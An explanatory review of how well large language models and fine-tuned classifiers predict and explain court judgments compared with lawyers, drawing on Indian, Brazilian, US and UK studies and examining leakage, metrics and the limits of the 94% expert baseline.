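# Do large language models predict and explain court judgments as well as expert lawyers? The evidence and how to test the claim

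## What legal judgment prediction is and what "expert level" can mean

Legal judgment prediction is the task of stating the outcome of a court case from a text about the case, whether or not the court has already decided it. The field draws on both law and natural language processing. An early dataset, from a 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights, had 584 cases, and a Chinese dataset two years later had more than 2.6 million criminal cases (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021, *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*). Since about 2023, researchers have also given the task to large language models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2, which generate text and so can give reasons as well as an outcome. Some of these researchers compare the results with lawyers' work, and a few report explanations as good as a lawyer's or better.

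The outcome a model must predict varies with the legal system. In the Chinese criminal cases, it must predict the law article, the charge and the prison term. *LawLLM* (2024) uses four possible outcomes for US cases: the plaintiff wins, the defendant wins, the parties settle, or the court dismisses the case. Much of the evidence comparing models with lawyers comes from the Supreme Court of India, where the task is to predict whether an appeal succeeds.

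### One appeal, part by part

A short Indian appeal, *Central Bank Of India vs Siriguppa Sugars & Chemicals Ltd. & Ors* (2007, judgment by P.K. Balasubramanyan), shows what the text of a case contains. The facts are that a sugar company had pledged its sugar to a bank as security for a loan and had not repaid it, and a revenue authority took the sugar from the bank's custody by force. The lower court's ruling comes next. With a wider dispute still pending, the High Court ordered that part of the money from the sale of the sugar should go to two officials, one acting for the farmers who had supplied the cane and one for the company's workers. The bank appealed.

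The argument was over who had first claim on the money. The Supreme Court relied on the sections of India's contract statute that define a pledge and let the lender keep the goods until the borrower pays. The precedents it cited included an English case of 1832, in which the Crown had no priority over a person holding pledged goods. It read narrowly an Indian case on the cane official's duty to see the growers paid. The court reasoned that the bank's right over the pledged sugar prevailed because the farmers and workers were only unsecured creditors as long as the company was not in liquidation. It allowed the appeals and set aside the High Court's order.

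Real judgments seldom separate these parts so clearly. For *Identification of Rhetorical Roles of Sentences in Indian Legal Judgments* (2019), senior law students had to label sentences by hand as lower court's ruling, argument, statute, precedent, "ratio" (the reasoning that carries the decision) and so on. To turn such documents into a prediction task, Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021), in *ILDC for CJPE*, collected 34,816 judgments of the Supreme Court of India from 1947 to April 2020, deleted the closing passages that state the result, and used the result as the answer to predict. Most of the court's reasoning stayed in, and it can reveal the result, a fault known as leakage.

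### Two outcomes, and the appeals that half succeed

Malik and colleagues label a judgment 1 if the court allowed the appeal and 0 if it dismissed it. Many judgments decide several appeals at once, and the whole document gets a 1 if even one of them succeeded, so an appellant who won one appeal out of five counts as a winner.

Swiss researchers handled the same difficulty by simplifying their data. The Federal Supreme Court of Switzerland has six kinds of result, including partial approval, partial dismissal and two purely formal endings. Niklaus and colleagues counted partial results as full ones and dropped the formal endings, along with every case whose main request had ended in both an approval and a dismissal. This reduced the dataset from about 141,600 decisions to 85,268. They say they did this to make the task more solvable, but practising lawyers also have to deal with mixed cases.

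Reducing outcomes to success or failure hides partly successful appeals, which can be much harder for models to recognise. *NyayaAnumana & INLegalLlama* (2024) kept "partly allowed" as a third outcome, which covered about 17% of its Supreme Court of India cases. Three fine-tuned models recognised 77% to 82% of the appeals that had wholly failed or wholly succeeded, but only 17% to 22% of the partly successful ones.

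"Outcome" can also mean either the first ruling or the result after every appeal, as *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) points out. The sugar case is labeled 1, even though the Supreme Court had ruled only on an interim order and the main dispute was still pending in the High Court.

### How each kind of model arrives at an answer

A fine-tuned legal model is a fairly small language model, usually BERT or one of its relatives (RoBERTa, XLNet), that ends in a classifier. Training has two stages. In the first, BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides (Greco and Tagarelli, 2023, *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models*). InLegalBERT had extra training of this kind on Indian legal text (*Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain*, 2022). In the second stage, training on thousands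 of labelled cases adjusts the model's parameters until its output, a number between 0 and 1, is high for allowed appeals and low for dismissed ones. For a new case, a number above 0.5 normally counts as "allowed".

A model that outputs only a number gives no reasons for its prediction, so researchers have to extract them afterwards. One method, described in Exploration Lab's *Court Judgment Prediction with Explanation (CJPE)*, is to hide one sentence of the input text at a time and record how much the number changes. The sentences whose removal changes it most serve as the explanation.

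A large language model continues a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its prediction is whatever verdict appears in the continuation. *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) introduced PredEx, a collection of 15,222 Indian judgments in which law students marked the decisive passages. The paper's prompt described the task, stated what 0 and 1 stand for, gave two example cases with answers, and then set out the new case. The continuation may contain no verdict or more than one. For one appeal, the model Zephyr produced both "allowed" and "not allowed", with identical explanations, and Gemini Pro sometimes wrote its decision in Chinese. Nigam and colleagues left cases out of the scoring when a model returned no result, so a large language model's score may rest on fewer cases than a classifier's. They used 12,178 cases for instruction tuning,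 which is further training on examples of an instruction and the desired answer, meant to make the output more regular.

### Long judgments and short inputs

Both kinds of model can process a limited number of tokens at once, 512 for BERT and 4,096 for Llama-2. The judgments in PredEx average about 4,500 tokens, and the longest has 117,733, so a standard BERT model can fit about a ninth of an average judgment.

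The simplest remedy is to give the model only part of the document. Malik and colleagues tried the beginning, the middle, the end and combinations of these, and the last 512 tokens worked best. BERT predicted 67% of outcomes correctly from the end of the document and between 58% and 64% from the other cuts. They explain that the rationale for a judgment usually appears near its end. Nigam and colleagues followed them and gave Llama-2 the last 1,000 words of each case. This is sensible engineering, but the end is also the part of the text where leakage is most likely.

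One can instead split the document into chunks, predict an outcome from each, and combine the predictions by vote. Malik and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 62% this way, compared with 71% when given the last 512 tokens, perhaps because a chunk of procedural history counts as much as the chunk containing the reasoning.

Hierarchical models did better. They split the document into chunks of 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100. The language model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and a second, smaller network takes these lists in order and makes a single prediction from all of them. With XLNet as the language model, accuracy rose from 70% to 78%, the best result in that study. Niklaus and colleagues, who gave their models only the facts section, saw a similar benefit from hierarchical models and from a BERT extended to 2,048 tokens. The gain came mostly on cases of between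 512 and 2,048 tokens. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024) instead selects sentences by their role, keeping facts, statutes and precedents.

Current large language models accept far longer texts than Llama-2 did, often whole judgments. The earlier limits on text length still matter for interpreting results from 2021 to 2024, which are a large part of the evidence.

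### Accuracy, base rate and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of cases predicted correctly. It means little without the base rate, which is how often the more common outcome occurs. If a court hears 100 appeals and dismisses 70, a program that always outputs "dismissed" is 70% accurate without any knowledge of law.

Macro-F1 exposes this. For each outcome, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right, and recall is the share of the cases with that outcome that the model caught. The F1 score combines them:

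F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "dismissed", the constant program has precision 0.70 and recall 1, which gives an F1 of 0.82. For "allowed" it catches nothing, so its F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.41. Compare a model that makes real distinctions but errs often:

| | Always "dismissed" | Model that distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed appeals predicted correctly (of 70) | 70 | 50 |
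| Allowed appeals predicted correctly (of 30) | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| F1 for "dismissed" | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| F1 for "allowed" | 0 | 0.57 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The Swiss data show the same thing on real cases. Always answering "dismissal" on the German-language test set is right 80.3% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 0.445. The hierarchical BERT model had a higher macro-F1, 0.685, but was right only 77.1% of the time, so accuracy alone would rank it below a program that ignores the case.

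Papers do not all compute macro-F1 in the same way. Some average precision and recall separately over the outcomes, then combine the two averages. In the PredEx results, the fine-tuned models' scores fit this second formula, while the large language models' scores fit the one given above. The difference matters most for models that predict one outcome much more often than the other. Llama-2, when predicting and explaining together, has a reported macro-F1 of 0.38, but the second formula would give 0.51 for the same predictions. Accuracy is the safer comparison on the PredEx test set, which has equal numbers of allowed and dismissed appeals.

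### Three abilities under one name

"Expert level" can mean predicting what courts do, reaching legally correct results, or explaining a result as well as a lawyer would. A model can have one of these abilities without the others.

Predictions are scored against the court's recorded decision, and the fair comparison is with lawyers who predicted the outcomes of the same cases. In the study by Malik and colleagues, five lawyers averaged 94%. The task tests skill at anticipating judges, which depends only partly on legal merit. Legal experts advising Malik and colleagues said that a judge's identity can strongly indicate the outcome, so the team removed judges' names, expecting to lose some accuracy. A lawyer advising a client would use that information.

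Litigants and their lawyers want to predict judgments because they must choose which cases to bring and when to settle. Greco and Tagarelli list commercial tools for this, including Blue J Legal's for tax disputes. A wrong prediction can lead a client to settle a good claim for too little or pay to pursue a hopeless one. *Node Classification With Integrated Reject Option* (2024) argues that a model should therefore be free to decline to predict, because reliable answers on a few cases are more useful than an answer on every case.

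Legal correctness needs a different standard, because past decisions can be wrong. In the sugar case, a perfect predictor of the High Court would have predicted that the money would go to the farmers and the workers, but the Supreme Court held that order to be an error. A model trained to match past decisions will match the mistaken ones too, so its correctness has to be tested against something else, perhaps a higher court's ruling or the agreed view of several lawyers. The likely users are judges and court staff. The usual argument for building such systems is India's backlog of cases, and the stated aim is to aid judges, not replace them. Errors harm parties who never chose the tool. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that errors damage public trust, and that a mistake as early as the sorting of new cases can send a dispute down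 the wrong procedure.

A model can predict the wrong outcome and still give an explanation that largely agrees with the court's. Nigam and colleagues print what Llama-2 wrote about the sugar case. Its text puts the bank's rights above those of the farmers and workers and describes the High Court's order as an error, as the Supreme Court did, but then wrongly concludes that the appeal "will be rejected". The explanation would still do well on a similarity score, which measures how alike two texts are, although it also calls the farmers and workers "secured creditors" in one place and cites paragraphs 15 and 16 for statements they do not contain. After instruction tuning, the model got the outcome right, but its explanation repeats the court's own paragraphs 18 and 19 almost word for word, so it may be copying rather than explaining.

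Even a sound explanation may have played no part in producing the prediction. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually led the model to its answer, which is a separate property from soundness.

Lawyers could use good explanations in research and drafting, where they can check them against the file. Most of the public cannot check them, as Hu and colleagues stress. People without legal training also describe their disputes more vaguely. *LexPilot* (2026), a test built on consultations with laypeople in Chinese civil cases, notes that existing prediction methods generally assume a case description written by a professional. Someone who relied on Llama-2's account of the sugar case without having the court's judgment could not tell that paragraph 15 does not contain what the model attributed to it.

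## How well lawyers predict the same cases

The 94% for lawyers comes from one small experiment. Malik and colleagues removed the decisions from 56 Supreme Court of India judgments and gave the texts to five students from a law professor's team. Each student read all 56 cases, predicted whether the appeal had succeeded, and marked the sentences that supported the prediction. They predicted 53, 51, 55, 50 and 54 of the outcomes correctly, which is between 89% and 98% each and 94% overall (263 of 280 predictions).

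Malik and colleagues attribute most of the mistakes to differences in how the annotators interpreted the legal language. A judgment may describe at length an argument that the court later rejects, and a reader who hasn't seen the closing lines can mistake that argument for the court's own view.

The annotators also tended to make the same mistakes. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Chance alone gives at least 50% agreement when there are only two possible answers, so a kappa of 0.82 means that two annotators gave the same answer in at least 91% of cases on average. If the 17 mistakes had been on 17 different cases, average agreement would have been about 88%. Several annotators must therefore have got some of the same cases wrong, which suggests that the mistakes came more from confusing texts than from careless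 reading.

### Limits of the 94% figure

On a 56-case test, each case changes accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. For the annotator with 53 right answers, the 95% interval (roughly, the range of true accuracies that fit the result) runs from about 85% to 98%. Pooling the five annotators narrows this range less than 280 independent predictions would, because all five read the same cases, and an unusually easy set would raise all their scores.

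The best model's 78% came from a different, much larger set of 1,517 test cases. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap, but an easier set of cases could explain part of it.

The bigger problem is that the annotators read the court's considerations as well as the facts, as Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) point out in *ClassActionPrediction*. Working out the outcome from the judges' reasoning shows that someone can follow a judgment. Lawyers don't have that reasoning when a client asks before the hearing whether an appeal is worth the money. The 94% is a reasonable standard for a model that reads the same document, but it is very weak evidence of how well lawyers forecast.

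The 94% is the experts' accuracy, measured against the court's decisions. Semo and colleagues write that the experts "agreed with the judges" in 94% of cases, and later papers sometimes call the figure an agreement rate. The annotators' agreement with one another is a separate figure, a kappa of 0.82.

Researchers still use these 56 cases. Nigam and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on 54 of them, and *Vichara* (2026), which describes a system for predicting and explaining Indian appeals, uses all 56 as one of its two benchmarks. With so few cases, a model that gets two more right than another appears to be almost four percentage points better.

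### Brazilian judges and clerks against the models

*Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* (de Menezes-Neto and Clementino, 2022) found that models beat experts at predicting appeals in Brazil's federal small claims courts. These courts hear low-value claims against the federal government and its agencies, about two thirds of them over social security or welfare benefits. The models and experts predicted whether the three-judge panel hearing each appeal would affirm or reverse the first ruling, with partial reversals counted as reversals.

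The experts were 5 federal judges and 17 judicial clerks, who averaged about 11 years in the federal courts, including 8 in small claims work. They predicted the outcomes of 690 appeals. Only one expert read each case, and each chose how many to do, from 5 to 56. They had the same text as the models, the full ruling of the first court, which contained none of the arguments made on appeal and nothing written by the panel.

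The fine-tuned legal models came in three designs and were trained on 612,961 appeals. Every test appeal dated from after the training period, so the models could not learn from decisions made later than the ones they had to predict, as they could have with a random split.

About 79% of appeals failed, so the researchers scored predictions by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead of accuracy. Taking "reverse" as the positive answer, TP is the number of reversals predicted correctly, TN the number of affirmed rulings predicted correctly, FP the number of affirmed rulings predicted as reversals, and FN the number of reversals missed:

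MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

On the 690 shared cases, the experts scored 0.125 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The best model, a version of ULMFiT that reads each ruling from the last word to the first, scored 0.353.

The sample held 145 reversals. A predictor that picked 145 appeals at random would find about 30 of them. If the experts and the model had each picked 145 appeals as likely reversals, the experts' MCC of 0.125 would correspond to about 45 correct picks, and the model's 0.353 to about 71. On this assumption, the experts did a little better than chance, and the model did much better but still missed about half the reversals. Its accuracy would be about 79%, the same as answering "affirm" every time.

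de Menezes-Neto and Clementino write that all their models beat even the top of the experts' 99% interval, which is 0.226. On the shared cases this is true of the ULMFiT models and of one built on BERT (0.333), but Big Bird, a model designed for long texts, scored 0.186. It may be no better than the experts.

The contrast with India is probably mostly due to what each group read. The Indian annotators read the reasoning of the court whose decision they had to predict. The Brazilian experts read one court's reasoning and had to predict how three other judges would rule on it, without knowing what the appellant had argued. Semo and colleagues describe the Brazilian input as the entire case description, which makes the two tasks sound alike, but the experts saw only the ruling under appeal.

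Training probably mattered too. The models had learned from more than half a million appeals with known results, while a judge or clerk may handle thousands of claims a year without following what happens to each one on appeal. Because only one expert read each case, nobody knows how much the experts would have agreed or whether a majority vote would have done better.

Some papers, such as *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), cite this result as evidence about large language models, but the Brazilian models were classifiers.

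### Predicting from the complaint alone

Semo and colleagues used an input even further from the court's own words, the complaint that the plaintiff's lawyers file to open the case. Their cases were US class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of a large group. They gave 200 complaints to legal experts employed by their company, Darrow, and to final-year law students. The experts, the students and a fine-tuned model called Longformer each predicted whether the plaintiff would win or lose. The model read only the first 2,048 tokens of each complaint.

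Longformer was right 63% of the time and the human experts 53.5%. Plaintiffs won 108 of the 200 cases, so predicting a plaintiff win every time would have scored 54%, slightly more than the experts.

The readers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On the 45 cases where they chose 4 or 5, their accuracy was 60%, against 67% for Longformer. Judging from the detailed scores, they predicted a win for the plaintiff in 33 of these cases, but plaintiffs won only 21. They may have overestimated the plaintiffs' chances because they had read only the plaintiffs' account.

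The 53.5% figure is weak evidence of how well lawyers predict judges because of how the test defined winning. Settlements counted as wins and made up 49% of the full dataset. Uncontested dismissals counted as losses and made up another 42%. So in about nine cases out of ten, the parties ended the dispute without a judge ruling on a contested question. A lawyer could assess the merits of a claim perfectly and still not know whether the defendant would pay to settle it.

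### Employment tribunals, with GPT-4 in the comparison

Unlike the studies above, *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024) compared large language models with lawyers on the same cases. It used 1,371 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal claims. Two PhD candidates specialising in UK employment law separately predicted the outcome of every case. They could research the law but could not look up the cases. The possible outcomes were that the claimant won, lost or partly won, or "other", which covers cases that ended for procedural reasons.

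People and models read short statements of the facts and claims, which GPT-4 had extracted from the judgments. The researchers fine-tuned T5, a fairly small language model, on 11,838 other cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not fine-tuned and received at most five example cases in the prompt. The scores below are accuracy. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they come from the prompt that gave each model its best F1 score.

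| | All cases, four outcomes | "Wins" and "partly wins" merged | Cases the lawyers marked as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two law PhD candidates (average) | 69.3% | 81.2% | 47.7% |
| T5, fine-tuned | 62.4% | 71.8% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9% | 69.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 54.0% | 67.5% | 46.5% |

With four possible outcomes, always answering "loses" would have been right in 45% of cases. The lawyers outscored both GPT models by about 15 points and T5 by 7. T5 beat the lawyers only on the cases the lawyers had marked as hard. That comparison is biased against the lawyers because it covers the cases they expected to get wrong, but it suggests that a model could help where a lawyer is unsure.

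GPT-4 correctly identified 54% of the partly successful claims, against 30% for the lawyers. Xie and colleagues suggest that it may cope better with complex litigation, but the gap could also arise because GPT-4 predicted partial success more often. It gave that answer about 460 times, when there were 305 such cases, and was right 36% of the time. The lawyers gave that answer sparingly and were right 55% of the time.

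The two PhD candidates often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, the two-rater counterpart of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, about half the Indian figure. Agreement is harder with four possible answers than with two, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, lawyers who read a judge's full reasoning mostly reach the same answer, while those who read a summary of the facts often disagree.

The summary of the facts may have made the outcomes easier to predict. Judges write up the facts after they know the result, and Xie and colleagues accept that the wording may hint at it. Some information was also missing, which may have made prediction harder. For instance, a statement of facts may omit that a claim was filed too late or that the hearing concerned only a preliminary question.

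GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models now, and the researchers describe the models' scores as baselines that better methods could raise. They add that the lawyers might also have done better with more time.

### Who counts as an expert

Across the four studies, lawyers did best when the text came from the court that decided the case. They scored 94% with its reasoning, 81% with a summary of its facts (on the simpler version of the UK task), and close to chance with only the lower court's ruling or the plaintiff's complaint. The studies also differ in their courts, cases and definitions of success, so they don't establish that the source of the text caused the difference. Because lawyers' accuracy varies this much, there is no single figure for a model to match.

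The studies also tested different kinds of people. The Indian study used a law professor's students, the UK study doctoral candidates, and the US study company staff and students. Posner and Saran object that it is unclear what baseline students provide compared with experienced professionals. Only the Brazilian study tested sitting judges, and their group barely beat chance. The Brazilian task was much harder, so this result is not a reason to prefer students, but it does show that long experience doesn't guarantee a high score.

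All these cases already had a result when the lawyers read them, unlike the pending US Supreme Court cases that experts and crowds have forecast.

### Lawyers forecasting their own cases

Lawyers usually predict the outcome of a case while working for one side of it. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, studied 481 litigators from 44 US states, each with a case expected to reach trial in 6 to 12 months. The lawyers named the minimum result they would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving at least that result. After each case ended, the researchers telephoned the lawyer to ask the outcome.

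The lawyers were overconfident. According to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, those who put their chances of meeting their goal at 86% to 100% did so only 70% of the time. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual results, did not improve with years of practice. Some of the lawyers were asked to list reasons they might fail before giving a probability. This technique had made people more realistic about general knowledge questions, but it made no difference for the lawyers.

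Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues offer several reasons for lawyers' overconfidence. Lawyers have a duty to argue hard for their clients, they need to look confident to attract clients, and they may overrate their control over a judge or jury. The paper also reviews a Dutch study of criminal lawyers, in which the more confident lawyers succeeded more often and specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners.

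In the US study, success meant reaching a goal that the lawyer had chosen, which could include a settlement, rather than correctly predicting a judgment. The final sample was also only 56% of the 859 lawyers who had answered the first survey, mainly because courts had postponed 331 of the trials beyond the end of the study. The results therefore cannot be compared with a model's accuracy. They are better evidence of whether clients can rely on a lawyer's stated confidence. A model whose stated confidence was more reliable could be useful to clients even if it were no more accurate than the lawyer. In the class action study, Longformer's stated confidence was off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 17.5 for the human readers.

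Lawyers' estimates also depend on how the possible outcomes are described. In six studies using tort, child custody and antitrust cases, *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) found that lawyers gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in greater detail. When the possible results were split into more specific ones, the separate probabilities tended to add up to more than 100%. A lawyer who has to choose between "allowed" and "dismissed" may therefore judge a case differently from one who is given a list of specific results.

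## GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 against fine-tuned legal models

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 compared large language models with fine-tuned legal models on Indian appeals. The fine-tuned models scored higher in two of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher in the third. Most of the disagreement seems to arise because the studies gave the models different parts of the judgment. Rival laboratories favouring their own methods probably don't explain it, since Shubham Kumar Nigam of the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur co-wrote all three studies.

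### Two worked examples against a full training set

Vats, Zope and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs – the Good, the Bad or the Indispensable?*, chose GPT-3.5 Turbo from several large language models because it predicted outcomes best. The prompt contained two earlier cases with their outcomes, followed by the case to predict. The fine-tuned models, including XLNet and InLegalBERT, had trained on the whole training set of Malik and colleagues. Every model received the same text, the last 512 tokens of the judgment after removing the closing decision.

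The main test had 256 cases. Five annotators had already read 56 of them for the human baseline, and another 100 were drawn at random. The other 100 involved statutes on gender or religion and were included to look for bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a macro-F1 of 0.565. All five fine-tuned models scored higher, from 0.603 for InCaseLaw, a model related to InLegalBERT, to 0.691 for XLNet.

GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly matched XLNet on a smaller test with 54 of the annotators' cases (the other two were used as examples in the prompt). It scored 0.645 against XLNet's 0.649 when it had to explain its prediction, and 0.585 when the prompt asked only for the outcome. Writing out reasons may help the model predict, but the improvement amounts to about three cases, and the two prompts also contained different worked examples.

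The macro-F1 tie between GPT-3.5 Turbo and XLNet is weak evidence that they perform equally well. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score corresponds to 35 correct answers out of 54, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 76% for its accuracy. XLNet had higher average precision (0.729 against 0.653) and recall (0.676 against 0.648), but its macro-F1 was level because it favoured one outcome. Macro-F1 can also be calculated from average precision and average recall, and XLNet would then lead by 0.70 to 0.65.

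Vats and colleagues also tested whether models could name the statutes that apply to a set of facts. On 245 cases, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had a macro-F1 of 0.387, against 0.333 for the best fine-tuned model. Its prompt listed the statutes' titles and descriptions, which the fine-tuned models had not seen. The researchers had no comparable information to include in the prompt for predicting outcomes, and they think this is partly why GPT-3.5 Turbo fell behind on that task. They add that it is easier for a fine-tuned model to learn to choose between two outcomes than among 80 statutes.

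### PredEx: 78% against 57%

The PredEx study used a much larger, balanced test set of 3,044 judgments from the Supreme Court and the High Courts. Nigam and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the same cases they used for instruction tuning. These models read each whole judgment in chunks, while the large language models read only its last 1,000 words.

| Model | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, outcome and explanation |
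|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 78.2% | – |
| XLNet, fine-tuned | 77.1% | – |
| InLegalBERT, fine-tuned | 75.3% | – |
| Gemini Pro | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 57.3% | 50.3% |
| Zephyr | 53.1% | – |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned on outcomes | 51.8% | – |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned on outcomes and explanations | 51.9% | 52.2% |

Tossing a coin for each of the 3,044 cases would usually give a score between 48.2% and 51.8%, so the instruction-tuned models are at the edge of that range or slightly outside it.

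The figures from Nigam and colleagues only partly support their claim that instruction tuning markedly improved the models' predictions. Tuning lowered Llama-2's accuracy by more than five points when it gave only the outcome, and raised it by two when it also had to explain. The one large gain was on the 54 cases from the annotators' set, where the number of right answers rose from 23 to 31. The untuned model had done worse than chance on those cases, so part of the gain may be because its score was unluckily low.

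The PredEx team paid for its own cloud computing and could not afford to run models of 40 or 70 billion parameters, so its results cover only smaller language models. It did not test GPT-3.5 Turbo on predicting outcomes.

### Facts first, then the rest of the case

*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* found the opposite. The researchers wanted to give the models what a judge has when a case arrives, without the court's reasoning. They used a classifier to label each sentence of a judgment by its role, then gave the models the facts alone before adding the statutes and precedents, the lower court's ruling and finally the parties' arguments. They tested the models on the same 1,517 Supreme Court judgments on which Malik and colleagues' best model had reached 78% with the reasoning included.

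The prompt told the model to act as a judge and give a judgment. In some runs it also contained the phrase "Think Step by Step", a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. The F1 scores were:

| Text given to the model | Llama-2-13b | Llama-2-70b | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.637 | 0.682 | 0.695 |
| Also statutes and precedents | 0.653 | 0.709 | 0.696 |
| Also the lower court's ruling | 0.645 | 0.728 | 0.717 |
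| Also the arguments | 0.669 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
| Facts, step by step | 0.656 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| Everything, step by step | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.740 |

(The 0.645 for Llama-2-13b looks like a misprint, since the precision and recall printed above it give 0.657.)

The fine-tuned models used only the facts. The best of them, a hierarchical InLegalBERT, scored 0.636, while XLNet scored 0.622 and BERT 0.594. Shortening the facts with summarisation software lowered all three scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.695 when it also used only the facts. Its best score, 0.740, isn't comparable with InLegalBERT's because it relied on text that the fine-tuned models were not given.

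Adding statutes and precedents improved prediction by almost three points for Llama-2-70b but only a tenth of a point for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the researchers report that they significantly improved prediction. Nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's improvement came from the lower court's ruling and the arguments, which added about two points each. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the smallest model most, adding three points on the fullest text, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing.

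The way the researchers handled long inputs complicates these steps. They split any input longer than 2,048 words into chunks, took the model's verdict on each, and used the majority verdict, with ties going to the appellant. If a model guessed "allowed" or "dismissed" at random with equal probability on each chunk, the appellant would win 75% of two-chunk cases, because only two "dismissed" verdicts produce a loss. The figure would be 69% with four chunks and 50% with three.

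The facts of a case usually fit into one chunk, while facts plus arguments and rulings may need two, so the tie rule will have applied more often as the researchers added text. The scores are consistent with a growing lean towards one outcome, which would raise precision above recall when the two outcomes are about equally common. GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision exceeded its recall by one point on the facts and by more than four on the facts with everything added. The paper's F1 combines the overall precision with the overall recall, so such a lean lowers it only slightly. Recall rose only from 0.689 to 0.713 between the facts and the fullest step-by-step version, about half the rise in F1. The extra text probably did help, but by less than the rise in F1 would indicate.

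### Why the winner changed

| | Vats and colleagues | Nigam and colleagues (PredEx) | *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 256 | 3,044 | 1,517 |
| Text for large language models | Last 512 tokens | Last 1,000 words | Facts, then more |
| Text for fine-tuned models | Last 512 tokens | Whole judgment, in chunks | Facts |
| Best large language model | GPT-3.5 Turbo, F1 0.565 | Gemini Pro, 58% accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo, F1 0.695 on facts |
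| Best fine-tuned model | XLNet, F1 0.691 | RoBERTa, 78% accuracy | InLegalBERT, F1 0.636 |

The shorter text that the large language models received can't be the main reason for the PredEx result, because XLNet still won by a clear margin when Vats and colleagues gave every model the same 512 tokens. The kind of text seems to matter more than the amount. The end of a judgment contains the court's reasoning, and a model fine-tuned on thousands of labelled endings can learn which phrases go with which result. GPT-3.5 Turbo had two examples to learn from. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the fine-tuned models lost most of their advantage.

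Labelled cases alone don't explain the advantage either, because Llama-2-7B was instruction-tuned on the same 12,178 cases as RoBERTa and stayed near 52%. Nigam and colleagues suspect the short input and the model's lack of knowledge of Indian law, but they did not run experiments to separate these causes.

The other possible explanation is model size. InLegalBERT, with about 110 million parameters, scored the same on the facts as Llama-2-13b, which has 13 billion, and lower than Llama-2-70b and GPT-3.5 Turbo. This suggests that a large language model must be very large for its general knowledge to make up for having no training on the task.

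Later results in *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) fit this reading. Its models were trained only on the factual passages that law students had marked in thousands of Indian judgments. On 2,389 test cases, XLNet was right 61% of the time and Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned on the same facts, 54%. Always answering "dismissed" would have scored 52%. So a facts-only input does not favour large language models as such, and the small one tested here again did worse than the fine-tuned model.

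Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), in *NyayaRAG*, got a similar result from Llama-3.1-8B without any tuning. It predicted 51% of outcomes correctly from the facts, with or without the relevant statutes and precedents. Accuracy rose to 62% with a summary of the whole judgment and 67% with the summary and statutes, but the summaries were written under instructions to include the court's decision. Only the paper's accuracy figures are worth using, because some rows of its results appear to duplicate one another and its F1 scores seem to follow different conventions from row to row.

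These 8-billion-parameter models perform near chance on facts. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored much higher in the 2024 study, at 0.637, though it is older and only modestly larger. The difference may come from how the researchers obtained the facts. In 2024 a classifier selected them, so the models would also have received any reasoning it mislabelled as fact. TathyaNyaya's own data show how much this can matter. XLNet's accuracy reached as high as 81% on facts extracted by a website's automatic tool, whose labels the researchers call unreliable.

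Half the appeals in PredEx succeeded, so a score of 57% is a small but real improvement on guessing. But appeals succeeded in 61% of the test cases that use the website's automatically extracted facts, so a model that always answered "allowed" would outscore most of the large language models in this section.

### "Yet to achieve expert-level performance"

The paper reporting the 2024 input experiment concludes that large language models are "yet to achieve expert-level performance" in predicting and explaining judgments. For prediction, the evidence is that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.74, while lawyers scored 94% in the study by Malik and colleagues.

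The 2024 study can't show how the models compare with those lawyers, because it deliberately withheld from the models the reasoning that the lawyers had read. The lawyers' figure is also an accuracy, while the models' is an F1 score. In the 2024 study, three lawyers rated explanations, but no lawyer predicted an outcome from the facts.

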